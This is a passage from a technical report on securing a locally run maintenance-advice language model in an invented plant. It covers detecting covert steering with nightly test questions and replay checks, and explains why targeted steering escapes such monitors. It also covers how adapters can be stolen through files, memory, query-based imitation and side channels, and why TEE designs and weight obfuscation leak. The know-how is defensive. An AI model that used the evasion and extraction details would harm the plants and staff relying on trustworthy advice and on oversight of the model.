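An untouched model can give different outputs for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same input 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order depends on the hardware, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling.

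A PC with one user avoids most of this. The same work found that outputs can be identical if the model, runtime and device stay fixed and the software handles each request the same way regardless of what other requests are running. The llama.cpp server combines simultaneous requests by default, so the nightly test should send one question at a time while nobody is using the assistant. Each type of PC needs its own reference answers. An engineer can run the questions many times on an untouched PC and count how often an answer changes.

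Suppose one answer in 1,000 changes for harmless reasons. With 60 questions, each PC has a 5.8% chance of at least one changed answer per night, so the 40 PCs of the invented plant would raise 2.3 false alarms a night. Staff would soon ignore them. The plant could respond only when two or more answers change:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms across 40 PCs | Chance of catching steering that alters 5% of answers |
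|---|---|---|
| One changed answer | 2.3 a night | 95% |
| Two changed answers | One every two weeks | 81% |
| One changed answer, then another among 60 new questions | One a week | 91% |

The last rule is probably the best compromise, and the extra questions take only machine time. All three rows are based on the assumption that harmless changes are independent. If an approved driver update alters the rounding on every PC, all 40 may raise an alarm on the same night, though that would make the cause easy to guess.

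Some statistical tests also react strongly to a change of settings. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of how to detect secret model swaps by providers, one method flagged a change of sampling temperature in every session, while another treated it as normal variation. A cloud customer wants to ignore such changes because providers make them legitimately, but a plant that has fixed its own settings wants to know about them.

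### Steering that the test questions miss

The calculation with 60 questions assumes that steering alters answers more or less at random. An attacker may want to alter only the advice about one machine, and even 600 questions about other machines would not detect this. The malicious add-on that Yan and colleagues built acted only on shopping questions and did not change the fluency of the text.

In studies of swapped models, detection weakens quickly as the share of swapped answers falls. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, a test over eight turns of conversation caught every session where a different model wrote all the later answers, 78% to 79% of those where it wrote half, and 35% to 36% of those where it wrote a quarter. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that some tests designed to tolerate legitimate settings could not detect a swap of 10% of answers with 200 requests.

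The plant can write test questions for each machine and each hazardous task, but it can also check real work, which avoids having to guess which topic an attacker would choose. If each PC sends its questions and answers to the office server, a reference PC can process them again at night and compare the results. At 20 seconds each, 200 questions a day take about 67 minutes on a Jetson.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a comparison of this type, though not on steering. They fed the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and checked whether the copy would have chosen each token. Over 98% of tokens matched when nothing was wrong. That still allows up to four mismatches in a 200-token answer, so they set the alarm threshold from runs they knew to be correct. They detected a model secretly quantized to 4 bits within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for subtler changes. Detection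 worked best when the trusted copy ran on the same type of hardware as the model being checked.

The plant's reference PC also needs the same retrieved manual passages as the original PC, so the log has to include them. But an administrator who can alter the running model may also be able to alter the log. Technicians can report answers that contradict the manual, which costs nothing and does not depend on the PC's records.

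### Asking the model whether it is being steered

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report when someone is steering them. The best model then reported the steering in 95.5% of trials and the worst in 43.3%, with no false reports on normal inputs. Without the training, the rates were 0% to 8%.

Detection fell to between 0% and 9% when the researchers calculated the vectors by a method that produced quite different directions. The training also cut one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and it made models easier to steer towards wrong answers in all five cases where the researchers tested for this effect.

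*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some open models detect steering at moderate rates without special training and with no false positives, and that a small trained addition improves detection considerably. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a problem with how such experiments count false positives. They added trials in which an unusual prompt, rather than steering, pushed the model towards a topic. Four open models often reported these as steering, even when instructions explained the difference. The models seemed to detect that something was odd without identifying the cause.

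Oddly worded questions are common in a plant and steering is presumably rare, so most of a model's reports that it is being steered would be false alarms. An attacker may also control the runtime that the reports pass through. A plant should not rely on these reports, and training a small model to produce them could make its maintenance advice worse.

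## Keeping weights and adapters from being copied

Copying a model changes nothing on the device. The hashes still match the manifest and the nightly test questions get their usual answers, so someone could copy a plant's adapter without the plant's staff ever finding out. Protection has to be in place beforehand, and the right measures depend on how a copy could leave the device.

| Route | Access it needs | Best copy that researchers have shown |
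|---|---|---|
| Files on storage | An account that can read them, or an unencrypted drive | Exact |
| Memory of a running device | Administrator rights, or an opened case | Nearly exact |
| Stolen or discarded hardware | Possession | Exact, unless encryption prevents it |
| Many questions | The screen, or a program that can send requests | A different model that gives similar answers |
| Side channels | Measuring equipment near the device | One layer of a tiny network, and hints about single weights of a language model |

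In the invented plant the target is the 50 MB adapter, because anyone can download the base weights.

### Files on the drive and weights in memory

If the technicians' shared account can read the adapter, anyone using that account could copy the file to a USB stick in about a second. The GGUF format has no encryption, so a copied file can be read without a key. The simplest defence is a file permission that lets only the runtime's account read the adapter. Technicians can then use the model only through the assistant's screen. An administrator can still override the permission.

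The best-known figures on how well developers protect model files come from phones. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites them from a large study of mobile apps, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020). According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all, and the researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones. Together that makes

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

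or about 80% of the apps. More recently, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files that Apple ships on six platforms and found readable weights. Apple may not consider those models secret. Neither study covers industrial PCs, but a plant shouldn't assume that a supplier has encrypted a model unless the supplier says so in writing.

Encrypting the model file alone is not enough to protect the weights. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that some apps encrypt their model files but leave the weights readable in memory. In *DeepFreeze* (2021), Won, Chatterjee and colleagues copied models from a Raspberry Pi with an Intel accelerator stick. Using physical access and equipment they priced at under 10 dollars, they recovered the full structure of the models and all but 0.04% of the weights correctly. The copies lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. Intel's model encryption made no difference, because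 the device has to decrypt a model before running it.

That result comes from one old board and depended on conditions. At the higher error rates other researchers had reported, the copies lost up to 70% in accuracy. An industrial PC may be harder or easier to read this way. An administrator doesn't need this method, because the operating system lets administrators read other programs' memory. The list of administrator accounts therefore matters as much for secrecy as for steering.

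### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who can only use the screen can still collect a model's answers to questions and train another model to imitate it. The new model behaves like the original but has its own weights. In *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on quantized models with at most 1,000 questions. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate a Qwen model with 7 billion, and automatically scored how close each model's answers came in meaning to reference texts.

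| Model | Score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Original, 7 billion weights | 84.22 |
| Imitator before training | 81.40 |
| Imitator trained on ordinary questions | 83.75 |
| Imitator trained on purpose-built questions | 84.35 |

The best imitator matched the original's score, but the untrained model was already within three points of it, which makes the match less alarming. The score also doesn't measure how faithful the copy is. The original itself scores 84.22, so the score must compare outputs with outside reference answers, and two models can come equally close to those while disagreeing with each other.

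The benefit of the purpose-built questions is also uncertain. It is 0.6 points in the results above, but would be 6.4 points in the paper's main comparison, where the ordinary questions score only 77.97. Ding and colleagues do show that quantization offers no protection, since it lowered the original's score by only about a quarter of a point.

They reached their models through an online interface, not on an edge device. At the speeds measured for the mill assistant, 1,000 questions would take 5.6 hours on a Jetson and 21 hours on a RevPi. Technicians in the invented plant ask about 200 questions a day across 40 PCs, or five per PC. A limit of 50 a day for each account would inconvenience nobody, and asking 1,000 questions from one account would then take 20 days. The limit requires individual accounts, which the plant needs anyway, and it has to cover requests from other programs as well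 as questions typed on the screen.

Copying an adapter by questioning the assistant is a risk mainly where outsiders can use the assistant but can't reach its files, because a thief who can read the adapter file has no need to ask questions.

### Recovering weights from side channels

A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as the electromagnetic emission of a processor. Researchers have used side channels to steal encryption keys since the 1990s, and more recently have tried to use them to recover neural network weights.

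In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered some of the parameters of image-recognition networks running on NVIDIA Jetson devices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, the board that runs two of the factory assistants. They could choose the network's inputs, which made the task easier. An attacker can't choose a language model's inputs as freely, because the model replaces each token with a fixed vector before calculating anything.

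The same team also tried a language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, on a desktop graphics card. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They could detect the signal through glass from a metre away, but they say exploiting it is not yet practical.

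Nobody has publicly recovered a language model's weights in this way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network of any kind from an edge device.

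Qaiss and colleagues then simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements to see whether better equipment would change this. They counted how many measurements the attacker would need to make working copies of three image networks.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Perfect measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

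In the same simulation, recovering an encryption key took fewer than ten measurements. The difficulty of recovering a network's weights grows much faster with the number of layers than with the number of weights, for two reasons. A network discards information as it computes, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less and give an attacker less to compare. Computers also round the results of additions, so two different weights can produce the same total. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million measurements.

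A partial copy has some value, since an attacker who had recovered the first layers of these networks needed less training data to build an equivalent one. *Kraken* also points out that fine-tuning with LoRA leaves an attacker only a small part of the weights to steal. However, the plant's adapter still holds about 12.8 million numbers, more than the whole of ResNet-18, spread over 196 matrices. A plant should rank side channels last among the ways it could lose an adapter, and review that ranking every year or so.

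### Recovering words from a Raspberry Pi

The text that a model processes is easier to recover than its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (October 2026) reported recovering generated words from the electromagnetic emission of a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights in llama.cpp. They did not try to recover the weights, which are public for this model.

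Researchers trained a program to recognize 50 keywords, mostly medical, using recordings from a reference device. It correctly identified which of the 50 the language model had generated in 97.2% of cases, compared with 2% for random guessing. A second program chose from all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary and was right 94.3% of the time for words it had trained on.

For 25 words it had never encountered, the correct token was among its first 100 candidates in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54, but almost never among the first five. An eavesdropper would learn the subject of a conversation more often than its exact words.

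The team also reconstructed prompts, and the result contained the secret keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 attempts. However, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one keyword. Nobody has tested a technician's question about a hydraulic press with four passages of the manual attached, which would be much harder to reconstruct.

The conditions favoured the researchers, who had a reference device, fixed the processor's clock speed, held a probe against the board and used a timing signal that an intruder wouldn't have. They expect an attacker could overcome changes in clock speed and differences between sessions, but they didn't demonstrate it. They studied only a CPU. A graphics processor like the Jetson's runs faster and does more in parallel, which may make the attack harder.

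In most plants, someone who can hold a probe against the board could more easily photograph the screen or take the PC. The study matters more for a device that handles sensitive text in a public place. Alhalawani and colleagues list shielding and enclosures among the countermeasures, so a closed metal cabinet, which many plants already have, should help somewhat. They also suggest randomising the order of the calculations, but the runtime's developers would have to add that.

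### Encryption on a device that starts by itself

Full-disk encryption covers the adapter and everything derived from it, including logs, temporary files and the search index. Decryption will make the model load a little more slowly, but generating text should take about as long as before because the weights are in memory by then.

The weak point of disk encryption is the key, which a person can type at each start or the device can obtain by itself. In the second case, the TPM usually releases the key after an approved start. TechRadar's *Default BitLocker configuration isn’t enough* describes this as the default for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. With this setup, someone who removes the drive can't read it, but someone who steals the whole PC can switch it on, and it will unlock its own disk and wait at the login screen.

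TechRadar also notes that researchers with physical access have intercepted the key as it travelled from the TPM to the processor during start-up, in some cases in under a minute. A TPM built into the processor doesn't expose that connection, but researchers have extracted the secrets from one such design after two to three hours with the device.

Some small boards have no TPM. If the key is stored on the same memory card as the encrypted data, a thief who takes the card gets both.

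A start-up PIN closes much of this gap, because the TPM then releases nothing until someone types it. The invented plant's 40 PCs each restart about twice a year, so staff would type the PIN about 80 times a year, which is manageable. After a site-wide power cut, though, all 40 PCs would be waiting at once, and one person spending three minutes on each would need two hours. At an unattended pumping station, someone would have to travel to the site for every restart. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* adds that a PIN makes it harder to update devices remotely, and that anyone who forgets it is locked out until the support team supplies a recovery key.

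Microsoft offers a compromise called Network Unlock, which lets a PC that normally requires a PIN start without one while it has a wired connection to a particular server on the site. A thief who takes the PC elsewhere needs the PIN. This suits a factory well, provided that the server is in a locked room and someone on each shift knows the PIN in case the server fails.

Any device that restarts unattended must be able to get its decryption key without a person's help, so everything it needs to do this is either in the case or on the network. An attacker who controls both can also get the key, limited only by how hard the hardware is to open. The weights are also readable in memory while the model runs, unless the hardware isolates them from the operating system.

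### Binding an adapter to one PC

Disk encryption does not stop a logged-in user from copying the adapter to a USB stick. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises organisations to tie a model's encryption to individual devices where feasible, so that a copied file cannot be used on other devices.

The plant's server could do this in two steps. It encrypts the adapter once with a random key K. It then encrypts K separately for each PC, using a public key whose private half never leaves that PC's TPM:

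- C = Enc(K, adapter), the same 50 MB file for every PC
- w_i = Enc(pk_i, K), a few hundred bytes for PC number i

PC 7 can recover the key K from its wrapped copy, w_7, and use it to decrypt the file C. A laptop with copies of w_7 and C can't decrypt C, because it lacks PC 7's TPM. All 40 wrapped keys together take up about 10 KB.

Giving each PC its own K would add little, because all 40 hold the same adapter and a leak from any one of them exposes it. Using a new K for each version of the adapter is more useful, because an old K then cannot decrypt later versions. The manifest should contain the hash of the decrypted adapter, so that the loader checks the data it will run.

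Most of the ongoing work is administrative. If a repair replaces the main board, it also replaces the TPM, and the server has to issue a new wrapped key. Merging the adapter into the base weights simplified the checks at loading, but it also means decrypting 2 GB at each start instead of 50 MB. Administrators can still copy the decrypted adapter from memory.

### Disposal, repair and theft

The next owner of a discarded PC has unlimited time to examine its drive. Deleting the files is unreliable because flash storage moves data internally and can keep old copies where the operating system can't reach them. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. If the drive has only ever held encrypted data, destroying the 32-byte key makes all of it unreadable at once.

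*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current American guideline on sanitizing storage media. According to NIST (2025), which published it, the new edition expands the types of key that qualify for cryptographic erasure, explains how to destroy them, and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. The last point matters to any plant that keeps recovery keys on an office server, because anyone who obtains a copy left there can read the discarded drive.

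Erasure also fails for data written to the drive before the plant turned on encryption. The plant should therefore turn on encryption before it stores the first adapter. For highly sensitive models, the Canadian Centre advises destroying the storage. It also tells organisations to ask for key destruction as a feature when they buy devices, since it may be impossible to add later. A PC sent out for repair needs the same care as a discarded one, and the simplest precaution is to keep the drive.

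After a PC is stolen, the plant has to withdraw its access and decide whether to treat the adapter as disclosed. If the PC needed a PIN or the plant's server to start, the adapter is probably safe. If the PC unlocked itself, the plant should assume the adapter has been disclosed, because it cannot cancel a copied adapter as it can a password.

### What a stolen adapter reveals

A thief who copies an adapter trained on a plant's repair records can load it with the public base model and ask for advice on the plant's machines, with no log and no limit on the number of questions. He can't read the repair records directly from the adapter, because it contains only weights.

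The thief can also test whether a particular record was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen such tests for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and improves six of them by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. A plant that fine-tunes an open-weight model can't prevent this comparison, because the base model is public. The thief needs the record, or a good guess at it, to run the tests, so they could confirm a rumour about an accident or a customer's order but wouldn't reveal one he had never heard of.

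Direct recall is potentially worse. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers got GPT-2, an older language model, to reproduce exact passages of its training data. Models memorise rare and oddly formatted text more than ordinary prose, and e-mail addresses and phone numbers are especially vulnerable. Repair records are full of such text, including serial numbers, technicians' names and suppliers' direct phone numbers.

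How much of this a small adapter retains depends on its size, the length of training and how often a record repeats. The plant can get some idea by searching the 600 answers from its acceptance test for serial numbers and names that occur only in the records. Finding none is weak evidence that the adapter retained little, since the test questions weren't meant to draw out records.

It is better to remove names, phone numbers, customer details and passwords from the data before training. The assistant can explain how to replace a bearing without a record of who replaced one. Removing this data takes a few hours, and it is the only measure here that still helps after a thief has a perfect copy of the model.

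### When secrecy costs more than it saves

For an adapter trained on a published operator manual, like the mill assistant's, the plant can skip the device binding.

For repair records, a rough estimate helps, even with invented figures. The plant expects to lose 40 × 1% = 0.4 PCs a year. Suppose that one thief in a hundred is interested in the adapter, the others wanting only the hardware, and that disclosure would cost the plant €200,000. The expected loss is

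0.4 × 0.01 × €200,000 = €800 a year

At that price, it is worth switching on the disk encryption already included in the operating system and cleaning the records. New hardware for 40 PCs at €500 each, or €20,000 in total, is not worth buying. If a rival were actively seeking the records and half the thefts were on its behalf, the same calculation would give €40,000 a year, and the hardware would be worth buying.

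A plant may benefit more from spending on defences other than copy protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews 71 studies of models that run on users' devices. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property, but half of the proposed defences did. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to mislead a model, and the review found no papers on defending against them. A plant that buys what is on offer could therefore end up well protected against copying but poorly protected against wrong advice, which is the greater danger for a maintenance assistant.

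A plant should encrypt the disk even if it doesn't mind having its adapter stolen, because the same drive holds the credentials. A thief who finds a working password for the office server can do more harm with it than with any model.

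## Running the model inside protected hardware

Disk encryption no longer protects a model's weights and adapter once they are in the memory of a running device. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the operating system, can protect them there. Even someone with complete control of Linux or Windows can't read what is inside it.

Most research on this protection addresses the needs of companies that sell models. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on edge accelerators, describes manufacturers that license a model per device or per use. These companies want to hide the model from the customer who owns the device. A plant that trained its own adapter worries instead about an intruder or contractor who has obtained administrator rights. The plant can also reduce that risk by having fewer administrators, but a supplier can't limit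 how many its customers have.

### Two worlds on one chip

The usual TEE on phones and small Arm-based boards is Arm's TrustZone. It divides a device into a normal world, which runs Linux and its programs, and a secure world, which runs a separate small operating system and a few trusted applications. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, the secure world's operating system is OP-TEE, an open-source project described in NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* guide.

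The hardware enforces the division. The processor is always in either a secure or a non-secure state, and it switches only through a small program called the monitor. In the secure state it can read all memory, but in the non-secure state the memory controller blocks its access to protected regions. The controller also restricts peripherals that read memory directly, without going through the processor, because an intruder could otherwise use one to copy protected data.

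According to NVIDIA, a Linux program on a Jetson sends a request through a driver to the monitor. The monitor passes it to the secure world, where OP-TEE picks the trusted application that handles it, and the result returns by the same path. Trusted applications only respond to requests.

Protected hardware suits small secrets well. A trusted application could hold the private key that the assistant uses to log in to the office server, and sign each login request itself. An intruder with administrator rights might get the application to sign a request but couldn't extract the key.

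For a language model, the secure world would have to hold the runtime, the weights and the activations. An administrator could then not copy the adapter or steer the running model. But the question and the answer still pass through the normal world. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *FlexServe* that someone who controls Linux can read or change both when an ordinary program sends the request.

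In the invented plant, the system prompt and the manual passages would also come from the normal world. An intruder could delete a step from the answer on its way to the screen without changing the model. A TEE is therefore much better at keeping a model secret than at ensuring technicians see its unaltered answers.

### Why a language model fits badly

TrustZone typically protects only about eight regions of memory, each a single unbroken stretch. Device makers normally set aside a small region at start-up, which is enough for keys. But Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes 7.9 GB at 8 bits per weight.

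Permanently reserving that much memory leaves little for other programs on a 16 GB board. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the throughput of a database on the same board fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Reserving the memory only when someone asks a question is slow, because Linux scatters data across memory and has to move it to free a contiguous block. Allocating 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

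Freeing memory causes only part of the delay. *TZ-LLM*, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 11.6 seconds of preparation before Llama-3-8B could start on an answer in the secure world. Starting the runtime took 2.3 seconds, freeing memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Reading the 8 GB file from storage probably accounts for the rest, since that takes 4 seconds at the board's speed of 2 GB per second.

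Many boards have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip that multiplies matrices quickly. Device makers usually assign it to the normal world, where other programs need it, so a model in the secure world has to run on the ordinary processor cores. On the Shanghai team's board, reading a 512-token prompt this way took 164 seconds. The NPU made this step 12.5 times faster, which would cut the time to about 13 seconds, but made generating the answer only 1.3 times faster.

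Prompts of that length are normal in a plant. The mill assistant's four manual passages alone come to about 400 tokens.

Giving the secure world its own copy of the NPU's driver is a poor solution. The driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and any flaw in it would then be inside the part of the device that everything else relies on. Each switch of the NPU from one full driver to another also takes 32 milliseconds.

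The memory problem is easier for a plant than for a phone maker, because an industrial PC with 16 GB that runs one 2 GB assistant can reserve the memory at start-up and leave it reserved. The same reservation would take half the memory on the 4 GB RevPi. The accelerator problem is the same for plants and phone makers.

### How TZ-LLM moves memory and the NPU

A language model uses its layers in the same order every time, so the runtime always knows which weights it will need next. TZ-LLM uses this to prepare later layers while it computes the earlier ones:

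1. The secure world requests a block of memory from Linux and checks that it adjoins the previous block.
2. Linux reads the next part of the weight file, still encrypted, into that block.
3. The secure world extends the protected region over the block, checks the contents and decrypts them.
4. The processor and the NPU compute the layers that are ready.
5. After the answer, the secure world wipes blocks and returns them in reverse order, so the remaining region stays unbroken. If memory is plentiful, it keeps the first layers for the next question.

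The key to the weight file is itself encrypted under a key that the hardware protects, and only the secure world can use it.

The NPU driver is split in two. The full driver stays in Linux and handles scheduling and power. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and only starts jobs. When the model's turn comes in the queue, Linux hands over the NPU. The small driver then blocks Linux's access to it and waits for any unfinished job to end before letting the NPU read protected memory. This order prevents a job that Linux started earlier from reading the weights. The small driver also numbers its jobs so that a compromised Linux can't repeat or reorder them.

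### How FlexServe does it

Wu and colleagues, from the same institute in Shanghai, avoided the need for contiguous memory. They used a processor feature intended for virtual machines, which passes each memory access by Linux through an additional table. A small monitor program controls the table, and Linux cannot access memory that is missing from it.

When the model needs memory, Linux picks free pages from anywhere in memory. The monitor removes those pages from the table and from the similar tables that govern peripherals, and gives them to the secure world. When Linux runs short, it requests memory back and the secure runtime chooses which pages to release. The runtime can wipe pages that hold weights without saving them first, because an encrypted copy is on the drive. Setting aside 8 GB took 0.57 seconds.

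FlexServe also keeps the existing NPU driver instead of writing a second one. While the model uses the NPU, the monitor runs the driver in a sandbox that Linux can't access, and the NPU can read only protected pages. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds. When nobody is using the model, the monitor turns the additional table off so that other programs run at full speed. A hash stored in secure memory shows whether anyone altered the monitor in the meantime.

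| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 GB | NanoPC-T6, 16 GB |
| Models, at 8 bits per weight | 1.1 to 8 billion weights | 1.7 to 8 billion weights |
| Wait for the first token, compared with a simple TEE design without the NPU | 4 to 11 times shorter | 7 times shorter on average |
| Speed of generating text, compared with no protection | 1.3% to 4.9% slower | 0.6% to 6.3% slower |
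| Effect on other programs | Up to 6.7% slower while the model reads a prompt | 2.8% slower |

The speed-ups in the third row look large mainly because the simple design is so slow. Comparisons with an unprotected model are more useful to a buyer. When both versions had to load their weights from storage, TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer to produce its first token. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it was 13% to 19% slower on prompts of 512 tokens and up to 8.5 times slower on short ones. Keeping the weights in secure memory between questions removes much of this delay, and a dedicated PC could keep them there all day.

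FlexServe's main advantage also shrinks on a dedicated PC. Wu and colleagues compared it with a design that used the NPU and loaded weights in the background but still needed contiguous memory. The two started about equally fast when no other program occupied memory.

Neither system is a product. TZ-LLM runs on OpenHarmony, an operating system for phones and other consumer devices. FlexServe supports two families of models and uses an NPU interface that volunteers reverse-engineered because the manufacturer's runtime is closed. In FlexServe's design, the device vendor signs the trusted application that contains the runtime, so a plant using such a device would have to wait for the vendor whenever the runtime needed a security fix.

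### Disguised weights on an ordinary accelerator

Modifying a board's secure software is a lot of work, so other researchers looked for designs that leave the accelerator in the normal world. Early designs ran only the most sensitive layers inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) criticizes this approach for protecting only part of the model and underusing the accelerator.

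Later versions keep only the light operations in the TEE and send all the large matrix multiplications to an accelerator outside it. For an input X and a weight matrix W, the TEE gives the accelerator a disguised matrix W̃. The accelerator returns XW̃, and the TEE converts that into XW.

A small example uses two inputs and two columns of weights:

- The input is (2, 1), and the columns of W are (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.6).
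- The true result is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 and 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.2.
- The TEE multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The accelerator receives (−1, 3) and (5, 3).
- The accelerator calculates 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1 and 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13.
- The TEE swaps the results back and divides by 10 and 5, which gives 1.3 and 0.2.

The accelerator did the multiplication without holding the true weights. The TEE did only a swap and two divisions, which for a large matrix is far less work than the multiplication.

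Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. With a random matrix R, the accelerator would return X(W + R), and the TEE would have to subtract XR to recover XW. But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so using the accelerator would save the TEE no work. Designers therefore disguise the weights in ways that take little computation to undo.

### Why the disguises leak

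In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a September 2026 study from Tsinghua University, Zhou, Li and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that all seven use only four basic obfuscation methods.

| Disguise | Scheme that uses it | How the TEE undoes it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying each column by its own factor | TSQP | Divides each output by the factor | The proportions within each column |
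| Reordering the columns | TransLinkGuard | Puts the outputs back in order | Every column, in another position |
| Changing a few scattered weights | NNSplitter | Subtracts the effect of those changes | All the other weights |
| Adding a low-rank matrix, built like an adapter's BA | LoRO | Subtracts its effect using two thin matrices | Everything outside the few directions that the matrix covers |

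ArrowCloak, the most elaborate of the seven, combines factors, reordering and a low-rank matrix. Combining disguises has a limit, however. Multiplying columns twice has the same effect as multiplying them once by a different factor, and two reorderings amount to one. Zhou and colleagues proved that every cheap combination of the four can be rewritten as

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

where S holds the scattered changes, L is the low-rank matrix, D holds the factors and Π is the reordering. Stacking more of the same disguises therefore produces nothing new.

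None of the four mixes the columns with each other, which is their common weakness. In the small example, the accelerator received the column (−1, 3), which has the same proportions, and therefore the same direction, as the original (−0.2, 0.6). A column in a real model has hundreds of weights. If it has 768, a rank-2 matrix can disturb only two directions out of 768.

This matters more if the plant runs a fine-tuned open-weight model. Its directions stay close to those of the public base model, which can help an outsider interpret them.

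Zhou and colleagues tested the weakness on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive. They assumed the device's owner could see everything the accelerator received, knew the base model and had at most 1% as much labelled data as the original training used. They measured how accurate a copy the owner could build.

| What the copy started from | Average accuracy of the copy |
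|---|---|
| The public base model only | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights under all four disguises at once | 90.0% |
| The true weights | 91.1% |

Disguising the weights made almost no difference to a skilled thief. It did stop a careless one, whose copies started from the disguised weights unchanged and reached only about 40%.

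The averages come from one run for each combination of model and task. All the tasks were classification, so results may differ for a model that writes maintenance advice. The tests also covered only the mathematical disguise of each scheme, and a complete product might have other protections.

ArrowCloak was designed to counter ArrowMatch, an attack that had defeated factors and reordering. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the low-rank structure of its added matrix. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* had already reported weaknesses in a related approach, in which the TEE prepares random noise in advance to save work.

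Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme that mixes columns and rows. Copies made from the weights it protects averaged 62.2%, about the same as copies made without access to the weights. But they tested the scheme only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and ArrowCloak had also resisted the attacks known when it appeared. They do not claim that the new scheme is secure in general.

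The speed advantage is also unproven on small devices. In a prototype, one of the 12 blocks of a small model took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak and 903 under the new scheme. The graphics processor accounted for less than 1% of that time, and nearly all the rest was spent on work in the TEE and moving data. The prototype used Python and a slow connection between the TEE and the graphics processor, so a better version would be faster. Most disguises also work badly with quantization, according to *TZ-LLM*, and quantization is close to essential on a small board.

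Disguised weights are therefore a weak reason to pay more for a device. If a supplier advertises that its model runs "partly in a TEE", the plant should ask which weights leave the TEE and in what form.

Keeping only the adapter, which is very small, in the TEE has a similar problem. At every layer, the adapter's correction has to go back to the accelerator, where an administrator can observe it.

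### Attacks that TEE designs exclude

A threat model states which attackers a security design covers. The threat models of TZ-LLM and FlexServe both exclude physical attacks, side-channel attacks and attempts to stop the model from working.

| Access | Does a TEE like TZ-LLM keep the weights secret? |
|---|---|
| Using the screen | It changes nothing, because answers leave the TEE anyway |
| A local account | Yes, though file permissions can do the same |
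| Administrator rights | Yes, and this is its main purpose |
| An opened case | Not covered |
| Possession for days | Not covered, except that the file on the drive stays encrypted |

*TZ-LLM* excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not require a device to encrypt its memory. On a device without memory encryption, the protected weights are stored unencrypted in the memory chips, and only the processor's access rules keep other programs from reading them.

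NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* guide states that the Jetson Orin and Thor boards encrypt the secure world's memory to guard against someone snooping on the hardware. Thor also encrypts ordinary memory by default. This makes it harder to read the memory chips directly, but it does not stop an administrator, because the hardware decrypts the data for any program allowed to read it.

*Tessera* keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the NPU's on-chip memory, at the moment of use. It does this because people can physically reach edge devices. The paper also describes recovering all the weights of three small networks from an unprotected Jetson AGX Xavier without exploiting any flaw.

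By design, TZ-LLM exposes the size of each block of weights and the duration of each NPU job to Linux. This could reveal a model's structure but not its weights, and the structure of an open-weight model is already public.

A TEE also depends on secure boot, which Wu and colleagues assume has verified the monitor and the secure world's software.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

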